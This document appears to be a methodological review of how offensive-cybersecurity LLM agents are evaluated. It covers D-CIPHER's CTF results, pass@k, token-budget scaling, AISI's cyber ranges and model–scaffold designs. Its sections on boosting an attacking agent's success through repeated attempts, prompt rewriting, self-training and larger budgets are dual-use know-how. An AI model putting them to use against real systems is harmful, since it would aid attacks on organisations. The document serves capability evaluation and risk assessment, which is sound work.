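The first version of the paper, which the team later retitled, gives these results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The HackTheBox benchmark has 30 cryptography and 20 reverse engineering tasks.

| Agent | NYU CTF Bench, 200 tasks | Cybench, 40 tasks | HackTheBox, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent baseline | 13.0% (26) | 15.0% (6) | 38.0% (19) |
| EnIGMA | 13.5% (27) | 20.0% (8) | 26.0% (13) |
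| D-CIPHER | 19.0% (38) | 22.5% (9) | 44.0% (22) |
| D-CIPHER without Auto-prompter | 22.0% (44) | 20.0% (8) | 44.0% (22) |
| D-CIPHER without Planner | 14.0% (28) | – | – |

D-CIPHER's lead over EnIGMA on Cybench is a single task, which is far too little to show that one scaffold is better.

On NYU CTF Bench the complete system solved 38 tasks and EnIGMA 27, a lead of 5.5 percentage points. If the two agents had worked on separate random samples of tasks, the standard error of that difference would be

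$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{200} + \frac{0.135 \times 0.865}{200}} \approx 0.037$$

or 3.7 points. The lead is 1.5 times the standard error, and two equally good agents would differ by at least that much in about one comparison out of seven.

Both agents worked on the same 200 tasks, so comparing only the tasks that one solved and the other did not would be more informative. D-CIPHER must have solved 11 more of these than EnIGMA, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many such tasks there were. A split of 13 to 2 would be strong evidence, since tossing a coin for each task would produce a split at least that uneven less than one time in a hundred. A split of 26 to 15 would be weak evidence, since coin tosses would produce one at least that uneven more than one time in ten. Udeshi and colleagues used EnIGMA's transcripts to count its solutions by category, but they don't report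 how many tasks both agents solved.

The two agents may also have used different versions of the model. The team took EnIGMA's scores from its September 2024 paper, but ran D-CIPHER on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dated 22 October 2024. The HackTheBox results suggest that the model version affects scores. When the team reran the plain single-agent baseline with recent models, it solved 19 of the 50 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, six more than EnIGMA did with its additional tools. It is easier to explain that result by a better model than by tools that hurt performance.

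The baseline is therefore the fairer comparison. The same team ran it, and D-CIPHER's agents extend its code. Against the baseline, D-CIPHER's lead on HackTheBox is 6 points instead of 18. Over all three benchmarks, D-CIPHER solved 69 of 290 tasks and the baseline solved 51, a difference of 6.2 points with an unpaired standard error of about 3.4. D-CIPHER did better on every benchmark, so it probably does help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

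### What the Planner contributes

To test the Planner, the team removed it and gave the Auto-prompter's prompt to a single Executor, which had to solve the whole task. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of solved tasks on NYU CTF Bench fell from 38 to 28 (counts calculated from the published percentages).

| Category | Tasks | EnIGMA | D-CIPHER | Without Auto-prompter | Without Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
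| Cryptography | 52 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Forensics | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Binary exploitation | 39 | 7 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| Reverse engineering | 51 | 9 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Web | 19 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Miscellaneous | 24 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| All | 200 | 27 | 38 | 44 | 28 |

With Claude, removing the Planner left the number of solved web tasks unchanged and lowered each other category by one to three tasks. With GPT-4o, the total fell only from 21 to 18, and the number of solved miscellaneous tasks rose by one. Udeshi and colleagues write that removing the Planner lowered performance in every category, which doesn't match these results.

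The lone Executor also had a disadvantage unrelated to teamwork, because it saw only its last five commands and outputs and no other agent kept the full record. Removing the same restriction was one of the first changes Palisade made to improve the InterCode agent. A better test of the Planner would compare it with a single agent that has the same prompts, the same $3 budget and a complete history. The closest available comparison is the baseline, which kept its history and solved 26 tasks. A complete history alone was evidently not enough to match D-CIPHER, although the baseline also used different prompts.

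If the Planner's benefit is real, it clearly comes from eliciting ability the model already had, because the same model writes the plan and carries it out, and the Planner adds no human knowledge about the individual task. The category templates are closer to outside help, because people wrote the tips and chose which security programs to recommend. But the tips apply to every task in a category, and any serious competitor would know them.

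### What gets lost between Executors

A fresh history leaves out irrelevant text, but it also leaves out facts the Executor needs. All the agents share a container, so a script that one Executor writes is still there for the next, but the next Executor may not know that the script exists, what it does or why an earlier version failed.

A fact reaches the next Executor only if the first Executor puts it in the summary and the Planner then includes it in the new job description. Suppose each step preserves a given fact 95 percent of the time. A fact then arrives with probability $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$, and three independent facts all arrive with probability $0.95^6 \approx 0.74$. If an Executor runs out of rounds and still doesn't write a summary, the Planner receives only a warning.

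Udeshi and colleagues describe a cryptography task on which GPT-4o failed with D-CIPHER and succeeded with EnIGMA. The Planner delegated at once without exploring first. The first Executors finished their jobs, but every new one had to examine the files again, and errors began to appear. Some printed large files in full and filled their context. EnIGMA's single agent had tools for reading and editing long files, and it kept improving one script until it worked.

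On a reverse engineering task with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, D-CIPHER succeeded and EnIGMA failed. D-CIPHER's Planner combined two kinds of analysis and passed the findings on correctly, and the last Executor used them to write a working script. EnIGMA started by submitting plausible guesses and never analysed the program in depth. The researchers picked these two cases to illustrate the difference between the agents, so the cases cannot show how often each kind of failure occurs.

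A follow-up study, *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025), gives a rough idea of how often this happens. The researchers ran D-CIPHER with seven newer models and had another model compare each failed run with an expert's solution. It sorted the failures into 21 types, and one run could have several. Gaps in security knowledge were the most common type, while incorrect delegation was in the least common quarter. This suggests that poor teamwork is not the main obstacle. However, the judging model worked from a summary of each run, so it could easily have missed a small detail lost between two Executors.

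Some failures came more from the environment than from ability or teamwork. In the follow-up, DeepSeek V3 produced the correct image in the QR code task, but the decoding programs it tried did not work in the container. In the original experiments, one agent wrote a script for a debugger that lacked some needed utilities, then tried for several rounds to repair it and failed. METR would call the first failure spurious, and probably the second as well, since installing working software would remove them.

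### The Auto-prompter and binary exploitation

When the team removed the Auto-prompter, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved six more tasks on NYU CTF Bench. It solved 11 binary exploitation tasks instead of 5, one more web security task, and one fewer reverse engineering task.

Udeshi and colleagues examined five binary exploitation tasks that Claude solved only without the Auto-prompter:

- On a task about escaping from a restricted Python environment, the Auto-prompter understood the aim, but a misleading piece of encoded text threw it off. Its prompt made the other agents concentrate on the wrong variables.
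- On a second task, its commands kept producing errors, and it wrote no useful prompt.
- On a third, it missed the key facts about the program.
- On a fourth, it listed all the necessary steps but left out details that the Planner needed.
- On a fifth, it analysed the program correctly and wrote a detailed strategy, and the Planner failed anyway.

Only the first case clearly shows a bad prompt misleading the other agents. The fifth may have been an unlucky run, since the team's settings made the models' choices partly random. In the second and third cases, the Auto-prompter had only five rounds, and a few failed commands can use up most of those, so a longer exploration might have fixed the problem. The team suggests adding human-written tips to the generated prompt so that the other agents still have some guidance when the exploration goes wrong.

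The comparison is also imperfect because the Auto-prompter often used all its rounds running commands and never produced a prompt. The Planner then received the standard template, as it did in the version without an Auto-prompter. On those tasks, the two configurations differed only in random variation and the money already spent on the Auto-prompter.

The team nevertheless concludes that the Auto-prompter improves performance in most cases. In its four comparisons, D-CIPHER with the Auto-prompter solved two more tasks using GPT-4o on NYU CTF Bench, one more using Claude on Cybench, the same number on HackTheBox, and six fewer using Claude on NYU CTF Bench. Performance therefore improved in two of the four comparisons, and the net result was a loss of three tasks. The argument about cost is a little stronger, since solved tasks cost less on average with the Auto-prompter in all four. But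 the averages cover different sets of solved tasks, and the extra binary exploitation tasks solved without it may have been expensive.

### Reporting the better of two configurations

Udeshi and colleagues report in their abstract that D-CIPHER scored 22.0 percent on NYU CTF Bench, 22.5 percent on Cybench and 44.0 percent on HackTheBox, but no single configuration achieved all three scores. On the same benchmarks, in that order, the complete system scored 19.0, 22.5 and 44.0 percent, and the version without the Auto-prompter scored 22.0, 20.0 and 44.0 percent.

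Picking the higher score for each benchmark partly selects for luck, even with only two configurations. Suppose both have the same true solve rate $\mu$, and luck makes each measured score vary around it with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the scores are independent and roughly normally distributed, the higher one will on average be

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat{E}_1, \hat{E}_2)] = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx \mu + 0.56\,\sigma$$

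The excess grows with the number of configurations. The last column gives it in percentage points, assuming that every configuration solves 20 percent of 200 tasks on average. If each task had the same 20 percent chance of being solved in every run, $\sigma$ would be 2.8 points. The column uses half that value because real benchmarks mix easy and hopeless tasks, which makes the true $\sigma$ smaller.

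| Equally good configurations tried | Excess of the best score, in units of $\sigma$ | Points, if $\sigma$ = 2.8 | Points, if $\sigma$ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

If two configurations are equally good, an excess of about one point is likely. The three-point gap between 19.0 and 22.0 percent has an unpaired standard error of 4.0 points, so the results are compatible with either equal configurations or a real advantage for the version without the Auto-prompter. Running both versions several more times would settle the question.

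The 19.0 percent figure is the safer one to compare with other agents. The team designed its prompts and selected features on a separate set of 55 development tasks, which protects against choosing a design because it happened to score well on the test. The resulting design included the Auto-prompter. Dropping it after seeing the test scores gives up some of that protection and raises the apparent lead over EnIGMA from 5.5 to 8.5 points.

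Explaining the result by category carries the same risk. The rise from 5 to 11 in binary exploitation is the largest change among six categories, and the largest of six chance fluctuations will often look meaningful. The case studies make it more plausible that the Auto-prompter helps, but the team chose those cases because they already showed it helping.

### Temperature, top-p and output length

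Evaluators must also choose settings that control how the model selects each word. A model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, determines how these scores become probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

When the temperature $T$ is close to zero, the model nearly always picks the token with the highest score. A higher temperature makes it more likely to pick lower-scoring tokens. Top-p restricts the choice to the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so a value of 1.0 allows every token. A third setting limits the number of tokens in each response.

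In the original experiments, Udeshi and colleagues lowered GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 0.95, and the number of solved tasks fell from 21 to 18. This drop is more useful as a hint of how much the score varies by chance than as a sign that creativity helps, which is how they interpreted it. The two temperatures are hardly different, and the drop consists of one task in each of three categories. With GPT-4o, removing the Auto-prompter changed the score by two tasks and removing the Planner changed it by three, so neither effect is larger than this drop.

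In the follow-up, Shao and colleagues tested the settings more thoroughly by running D-CIPHER with Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 on 50 tasks from NYU CTF Bench. They changed one setting at a time, trying six temperatures from 0 to 1.0, eight values of top-p from 0.25 to 1.0, and response caps of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. They report that Claude did best at the default settings (a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 1.0 and a cap of 4,096 tokens), solving 38 tasks. They recommend high temperature and top-p for strong models, and a medium cap on responses because they believe longer ones distract the model.

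The same paper's appendix does not support these conclusions. It lists Claude's results as percentages by category, which convert to the following totals.

| Setting changed | Solved according to the main text | Solved according to the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 38 | 33 |
| Top-p 1.0 | 38 | 33 |
| Cap of 4,096 tokens | 38 | 28 |
| Cap of 8,192 tokens | Fewer than 38 | 38 |

The first three rows should describe the same default configuration, but the paper gives a different total in each. In the appendix, a temperature close to zero also yields 33 solved tasks, so the advantage of a high temperature disappears. The best top-p value is 0.5, with 34 solved tasks. The total rises from 20 to 28 to 38 as responses get longer, which contradicts the claim that a medium length is best.

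The row for 8,192 tokens matches Claude's main result in every category, so the main run may actually have used that cap. The conference version of *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2026) still gives 38 solved tasks as the baseline and 4,096 tokens as the default.

GPT-4.1 solved between 17 and 21 tasks at the six temperatures and between 15 and 21 at the eight values of top-p, with no steady trend in either. Its best result was with a cap of 4,096 tokens in both the main text and the appendix, but the results for other caps differ. The main text lists only 10 tasks solved at 8,192 tokens, while the appendix lists 10 at 2,048 and 18 at 8,192.

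Chance alone could make one configuration look convincingly better than the others in such a search. The three sets of tests contain 15 different configurations, and the best of 15 equally good ones will on average score 1.7 standard deviations above their mean. Claude's results for different top-p settings, given in the appendix, have a standard deviation of about three tasks, so even if the settings made no difference, the best configuration would score about five tasks above the average.

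Output length appears to have the largest effect, and its effect is the easiest to explain, because a low cap can cut off a response before the model finishes its reasoning or its script. This happened with o1-preview on Cybench. If the appendix is right, an evaluator who used the recommended cap of 4,096 tokens would miss ten of the tasks that Claude 4 Sonnet solved at 8,192.

### What counted as solved

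In the original experiments, Udeshi and colleagues counted a task as solved if the Planner submitted the right flag or if the flag appeared anywhere in the agents' conversations. They added the second condition because only the Planner can submit flags, and an Executor may find the flag without passing it on. Flags are long strings in a special format, so an accidental match is very unlikely.

Like Cybench's rule, this one is sensible for measuring what the model can do, but it is less suitable for judging whether dividing the work is a good idea. If an Executor finds the flag and the Planner never learns of it, the team has failed in a way one would expect from its design, yet the rule still counts the task as solved. The researchers don't report how many of the 38 solved tasks depended on this rule.

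The rule may also have affected the comparison with EnIGMA, whose scores came from another paper. If EnIGMA had to submit its flags to get credit, part of D-CIPHER's lead would come from more generous scoring. The rule would also count a flag that a model remembered from its training data and wrote in the conversation, even if the agent never submitted it.

### Runs that ended because the money ran out

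Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs ended at the $3 cost limit on about 105 of the 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench, based on the published percentages. Its Planner gave up on about 45 tasks and ran out of rounds on three. GPT-4o gave up on about 145 tasks and reached the cost limit on only 14.

When GPT-4o gives up with most of its budget unspent, an evaluator can try removing the option to give up or telling the agent to try another approach. If Claude reaches its spending limit, the result shows only that it did not solve the task for $3, so the 19.0 percent measures elicited ability under a tight budget.

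A larger budget might still not have helped much. The tasks Claude solved cost $0.52 on average, about a sixth of the limit, and took fewer rounds than the ones it failed. Udeshi and colleagues offer two explanations. D-CIPHER may solve only the easier tasks, which need few steps, or it may succeed only when it finds the right approach early and otherwise continue without progress until it reaches the limit. If the second explanation is correct, it would be better to spend another $3 on a new attempt than on continuing the old one.

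## Choosing the number of attempts and the compute budget

D-CIPHER stopped each run once it had cost $3. Other evaluators limit the rounds, tokens or hours an agent may use, and all of them must decide how many attempts it gets. These limits keep tests affordable, but a capable agent can fail simply because it ran out of budget.

### The chance of success in several attempts

A model's choices are partly random, so an agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Evaluators therefore often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, then

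$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Nobody knows $p$ exactly. Evaluators run the agent $n$ times, count the successes, $c$, and estimate pass@k as

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ runs, and the numerator is the number of those picks that contain only failures.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 12 runs. The estimate of pass@1 is $1 - 9/12$, or 25 percent. Of the 792 ways to pick five of the 12 runs, 126 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is $1 - 126/792$, or about 84 percent.

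Using 25 percent for $p$ in the first formula gives only 76 percent. This method gives results that are too low on average, because an estimate of $p$ that is too low raises the predicted chance of five failures by more than an estimate that is too high by the same amount reduces it. The second formula is unbiased as long as $k$ is no larger than $n$.

The pass@$k$ estimate can be far off for a single task. Three successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 5 to 57 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval), which puts pass@5 between 25 and 99 percent. If all 12 runs fail, the estimate is zero for every $k$. But an agent that succeeds in 22 percent of its attempts will fail 12 times in a row about 5 percent of the time, and its true pass@5 is 71 percent. Averaging over many tasks reduces these errors.

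A benchmark's average pass@10 also depends on how success is spread across the tasks. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of solving each task on every attempt, its pass@1 is 50 percent and its pass@10 is 99.9 percent. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, both are 50 percent. An evaluator therefore can't calculate pass@10 from a benchmark's pass@1 and has to repeat the runs.

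### Targets that cannot be reset

pass@k is a fair measure of a threat only if the attacker could really start again from the same point. Someone who has a copy of an encrypted file or a compiled program can try to crack it as often as they like. A live login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, and a server may block the address that the attempts come from.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, by Boyi Wei and colleagues, uses pass@k for targets that an attacker can reset or duplicate, which it calls non-stateful, and only pass@1 for targets that an attacker cannot, which it calls stateful. Other researchers call a task stateful whenever files and programs persist from one step to the next, and many such tasks can be reset between runs.

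Real targets often fall between the extremes. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that each failure locks the attacker out for good with probability $d$. The chance of success within $k$ attempts is then

$$p\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}, \qquad r=(1-p)(1-d)$$

With a 25 percent success rate per attempt and no lockouts, five attempts give a 76 percent chance of at least one success. If half of all failures lead to a lockout, the chance falls to 40 percent. If every failure leads to one, the chance is 25 percent, the same as pass@1.

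*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) gives some evidence of how much an active defence matters in cyber ranges, the simulated computer networks on which evaluators test multi-step attacks. In one scenario with 15 machines, a defending AI agent completely contained the attacking agent. In another, it tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45 percent.

Traces of earlier attempts left on a target can make later attempts easier. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on what a different model had already achieved on the same system. Evaluators who forget to reset a test machine between runs can therefore overestimate an agent's ability in the later runs.

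Attackers can also get around the limit of one attempt. As Wei and colleagues point out, they can gather information about a target, build a copy and practise on it. An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they hit can also move on to another victim after each failure. The pass@1 score is the right measure for one unprepared attack on one system, but it understates the danger from a criminal group that tries hundreds of similar companies.

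### Five ways to improve an agent with 8 GPU-hours

Wei and colleagues asked how far an attacker could improve an agent with little computing power and no outside help. They gave the attacker 8 hours on an Nvidia H100, an AI processor, and put the cost of that time at under $36. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an openly released model from 2024, with the original single-agent scaffold for NYU CTF Bench. They split 90 InterCode-CTF tasks into 54 for development and 36 for testing.

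The study tested five kinds of improvement. The attacker can repeat the attempt, allow more rounds within each attempt, or have the model read a failed attempt and add advice to the next prompt. The other two take place before the attack. In self-training, the attacker trains the model further on its own successful attempts. In workflow refinement, the model proposes new versions of the scaffold's control loop, and the attacker keeps the one that does best on the development tasks.

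The table gives the average number of test tasks solved, calculated from the published counts of failures. Not every row uses the whole budget.

| Improvement | Needs a resettable target | Solved before, of 36 | Solved after, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts instead of one | Yes | 20.9 | 29.0 |
| Ten attempts, with new advice in the prompt each time | Yes | 19.8 | 29.3 |
| 30 rounds instead of 10 | No | 17.3 | 20.9 |
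| Self-training, 5 passes over the data | No | 19.8 | 19.2 |
| Workflow refinement, 2 iterations | No | 19.8 | 22.8 |

The paper's main result is that 8 GPU-hours can improve performance by "more than 40%" relative to the baseline. The baseline pass@1 was 58 percent, so a 40 percent gain means a solve rate of about 81 percent, 23 percentage points higher. In the first two rows of the table, the solve rate reaches that level after ten attempts.

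The gain also compares one attempt with many, so it depends on the attacker being able to reset the target. Among the methods in the table that work without resets, workflow refinement did best, solving three more tasks, or about 15 percent. Adding rounds helped, but the team saw no further improvement beyond 40.

After ten attempts, rewriting the prompt was only 0.3 tasks ahead of simple repetition, and its largest lead at any point was less than one task. The two baseline figures for the unchanged agent, 19.8 and 20.9, differ by more than that. Repetition also uses less compute, since 8 GPU-hours allow up to 33 plain attempts but at most 15 with rewritten prompts. Wei and colleagues nevertheless conclude that rewriting the prompt is the most dangerous of the five methods because it makes the search more efficient. There is strong evidence that an attacker gains a lot from repeated attempts,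 but only weak evidence that rewriting the prompt adds much.

It is unclear whether self-training helped. The researchers write that training on just 33 successful attempts made the model consistently better on the test tasks, but their failure counts show that it solved slightly fewer of them in a single attempt. Longer training also made its attempts more alike, which makes repeated attempts less useful.

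On harder benchmarks, extra rounds made little difference. When the team raised the limit from 10 to 30 rounds, the average number of solved tasks rose from 2.0 to 2.5 of 40 on Cybench and from 5.1 to 6.8 of 200 on NYU CTF Bench. The agent needed a better scaffold before it could use the extra rounds. On NYU CTF Bench, failures at the round limit fell from 131 to 73, but failures from replies in the wrong format rose from 14 to 61, and those from histories too long for the model rose from 13 to 32.

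Apart from the check on whether a flag is correct, all the improvements came from the model itself, so they reflect elicitation of its ability without added human knowledge. Self-training also changes the model, so it counts as elicitation only for evaluators who, like METR, allow further training. The researchers recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and that they show it has stopped.

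### Scores keep rising with larger token budgets

More recent models can make use of far larger budgets than the 8 GPU-hours Qwen had. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports experiments with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns on its own tasks. The agents could run this long because the software compressed their older history as they worked.

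The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, which means that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If $B$ is the token budget, then over the tested range

$$S(B) \approx a + b\log_2 B$$

where $b$ is the gain from one doubling. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points for each. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

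Agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones, so a low token cap can make progress between generations look smaller than it is. AISI notes that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

The institute's researchers later looked for the point at which scores stop rising, testing ten models on 71 CTF tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). All ten were still improving at the cap. However, the paper uses a strict definition of a plateau, in which a curve counts as flat only if the score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens over the second half of the budget. Each model has 355 runs, five per task, so two successes in that second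 half are enough to count as "still improving". The finding rules out a completely flat curve but does not mean that every model was still making large gains.

Larger token budgets don't help on every kind of task. McFadyen and colleagues gave models 10 million tokens instead of the usual 16,000 on a test of medical conversations, and the score rose by only 0.3 points. The institute's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. Hacking tasks usually allow such checks.

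### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The range records each completed step, so evaluators can see how far an agent got before it failed.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution of the range. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

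Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete the range, but too few to rank models with similar results. If two agents each succeed half the time, their totals over ten attempts will differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests agents on a different set of ranges, also found that results varied a lot from run to run.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a cap of 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions, even for models that finish in about half of their longer attempts.

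In April, the institute found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to 100 million tokens and expected further gains beyond that. In a later analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, three of five models were still improving at the cap, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos Preview had levelled off. Sonnet seems to have reached the limit of its ability under that setup. Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score, partly because a run cannot score higher once it has completed all 32 steps.

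These results come from a range that evaluators can reset. Three successes in ten attempts give an estimated pass@5 of 92 percent, but an attacker on a real company network may not get five attempts. The Last Ones also has no active defenders, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks where the attacker already has access.

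### How a token cap changes time horizons

Evaluators also measure ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's 80 percent time horizon is how long humans need for the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time. The institute bases these human times partly on timing experts and partly on experts' estimates. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on hacking tasks at 16 minutes.

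That figure applies to a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI uses this low cap to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that it understates what models can do. With no cap, the newest models failed too few tasks for AISI to calculate a horizon.

A fixed token cap affects long tasks most. AISI compared 78 hacking tasks and found that those that take people longer also take agents more tokens. It roughly estimates that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. These figures are only a loose guide, because they imply that token use grows faster than human time, while AISI's fitted curve has it growing at the same rate or more slowly.

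The token cap can change the estimated horizon severalfold. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set, as AISI described it in May, takes people 12 hours. It depends on success declining with task length in the same way beyond the tested range.

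The estimated speed of progress also depends on the cap. In February 2026, the institute estimated that horizons at 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In its later analysis of models from the past year, the growth rate was about 60 percent higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to about 2.9 months, though this is only an illustration because the two analyses cover different periods. A low cap is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but the resulting horizon is not necessarily the longest task a model can do.

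### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can use them for one long attempt or divide them among several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options on five benchmarks outside hacking. On TerminalBench, the benchmark closest to hacking, agents do technical work through a command line. With a total of 10 million tokens, one long attempt solved 65.7 percent of the tasks, while ten attempts of 1 million tokens each solved 72.0 percent between them. With a total of less than about 5 million tokens, the single attempt did better because each short attempt ended too soon.

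Newer models gained less from several attempts and made better use of a long run. On TerminalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

The best way to divide the token budget among attempts also depends on how much work the task needs. Ten attempts at The Last Ones with 10 million tokens each would produce no complete solution, while in April Mythos Preview had about a 30 percent chance of completing it in one attempt with 100 million. Evaluators should first make each attempt long enough for success to be possible, then use the remaining budget for more attempts. If the target cannot be reset, a single long attempt is the relevant test anyway.

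### Matching the budget to the attacker

The right budget depends on which attacker the evaluation should represent, as does the choice of allowed setups. An evaluator can estimate how much that attacker would spend on one target, convert that amount into tokens at current prices, and set the number of attempts according to whether the target can be reset.

By this standard, common caps are low. An attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. A typical run by the later model GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a harder range, cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Ransomware groups could easily afford either amount. As prices fall, poorer attackers can afford larger budgets each year, so evaluators should report the budget in both tokens and money.

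Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A task that an agent solves in 30 percent of its $10 attempts costs about $33 per success. This figure is high at very low budgets because the agent rarely succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

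A cost-conscious attacker would probably choose the budget with the lowest cost per success. That budget is too low to represent an attacker who will pay much more to reach one particular target. To learn what such an attacker could do, evaluators need to keep raising the budget until new successes stop appearing.

Evaluators may not be able to afford as many attempts as an attacker can. If an agent succeeds in 1 percent of its $10 attempts, an attacker who can reset the target pays about $1,000 per success. An evaluator needs about 300 attempts, costing about $3,000, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Doing the same for all 71 of the institute's CTF tasks would cost more than $200,000 for each model.

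A graph of the score against the budget is more useful than a single score. Readers can find the budget that matches the attacker they are worried about, see whether the score was still rising when the test ended, and compare models at equal budgets. Two models may solve the same number of tasks at 2.5 million tokens but differ widely at 50 million.

Plotting success rate against token budget need not take more compute than measuring a single score at the highest budget. McFadyen and colleagues record how many tokens each successful run had used when it found the solution, and count the run as a success at that budget and every higher one. One set of long runs therefore provides the whole curve. This works as long as the agent would have behaved the same way under a lower cap, but an agent that knows its budget might pace itself differently.

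A flat curve does not prove that the model has reached its limit. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's score levelled off with Meta's prompt but rose again with Naptime.

The institute is working on ways to predict results at high budgets from runs with smaller budgets. The Last Ones shows why this is difficult. The rate of complete solutions was zero at every budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who had tested only up to 10 million would have had no trend to extend. The average number of completed steps was already rising at those budgets, so partial credit is a better basis for prediction.

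## Separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's

A score always comes from one model in one scaffold. When a team reports a higher score with both a newer model and a newer scaffold, the score alone cannot show which of them helped. To find out, evaluators can use a crossed design, which runs every model in every scaffold with the same tasks and budget.

### Main effects and interactions

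The scaffold's main effect is the change in score when evaluators switch scaffolds, averaged over all the models. The model's main effect is the change in score when they switch models, averaged over all the scaffolds. Scaffold and model interact when the benefit of a scaffold depends on the model. If a new scaffold adds five points to every model's score, there is no interaction. If it adds ten points for one of two models and none for the other, the average gain is still five points, but neither model gains five points.

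In symbols, the score of model $m$ in scaffold $s$ is

$$Y_{ms} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average lies above or below it, and $\beta_s$ is the same for the scaffold. The interaction, $\gamma_{ms}$, is whatever remains.

In a small crossed design, Udeshi and colleagues ran three models in both D-CIPHER and the single-agent baseline on the 200 tasks of NYU CTF Bench.

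| Model | Baseline | D-CIPHER | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0% (26) | 19.0% (38) | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% (12) | 10.5% (21) | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.0% (12) | 6.5% (13) | 0.5 |
| Average | 8.3% | 12.0% | 3.7 |

The scaffold's main effect is 3.7 points, but none of the three models gained that amount. The average of all six scores is 10.2 percent. GPT-4 Turbo's average is 3.9 points below that, and D-CIPHER's is 1.8 points above it. If the scaffold had helped every model equally, GPT-4 Turbo would have scored 8.1 percent in D-CIPHER (10.2 − 3.9 + 1.8). It scored 6.5 percent, so its interaction term is −1.6 points.

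How much D-CIPHER adds depends on the model and on how the gain is measured. An evaluator who tested it only with GPT-4 Turbo would have concluded that dividing the work barely helps, while one who used only Claude would have reported 46 percent more tasks solved. Claude gained the most points, but GPT-4o had a larger relative gain, solving 75 percent more tasks than before.

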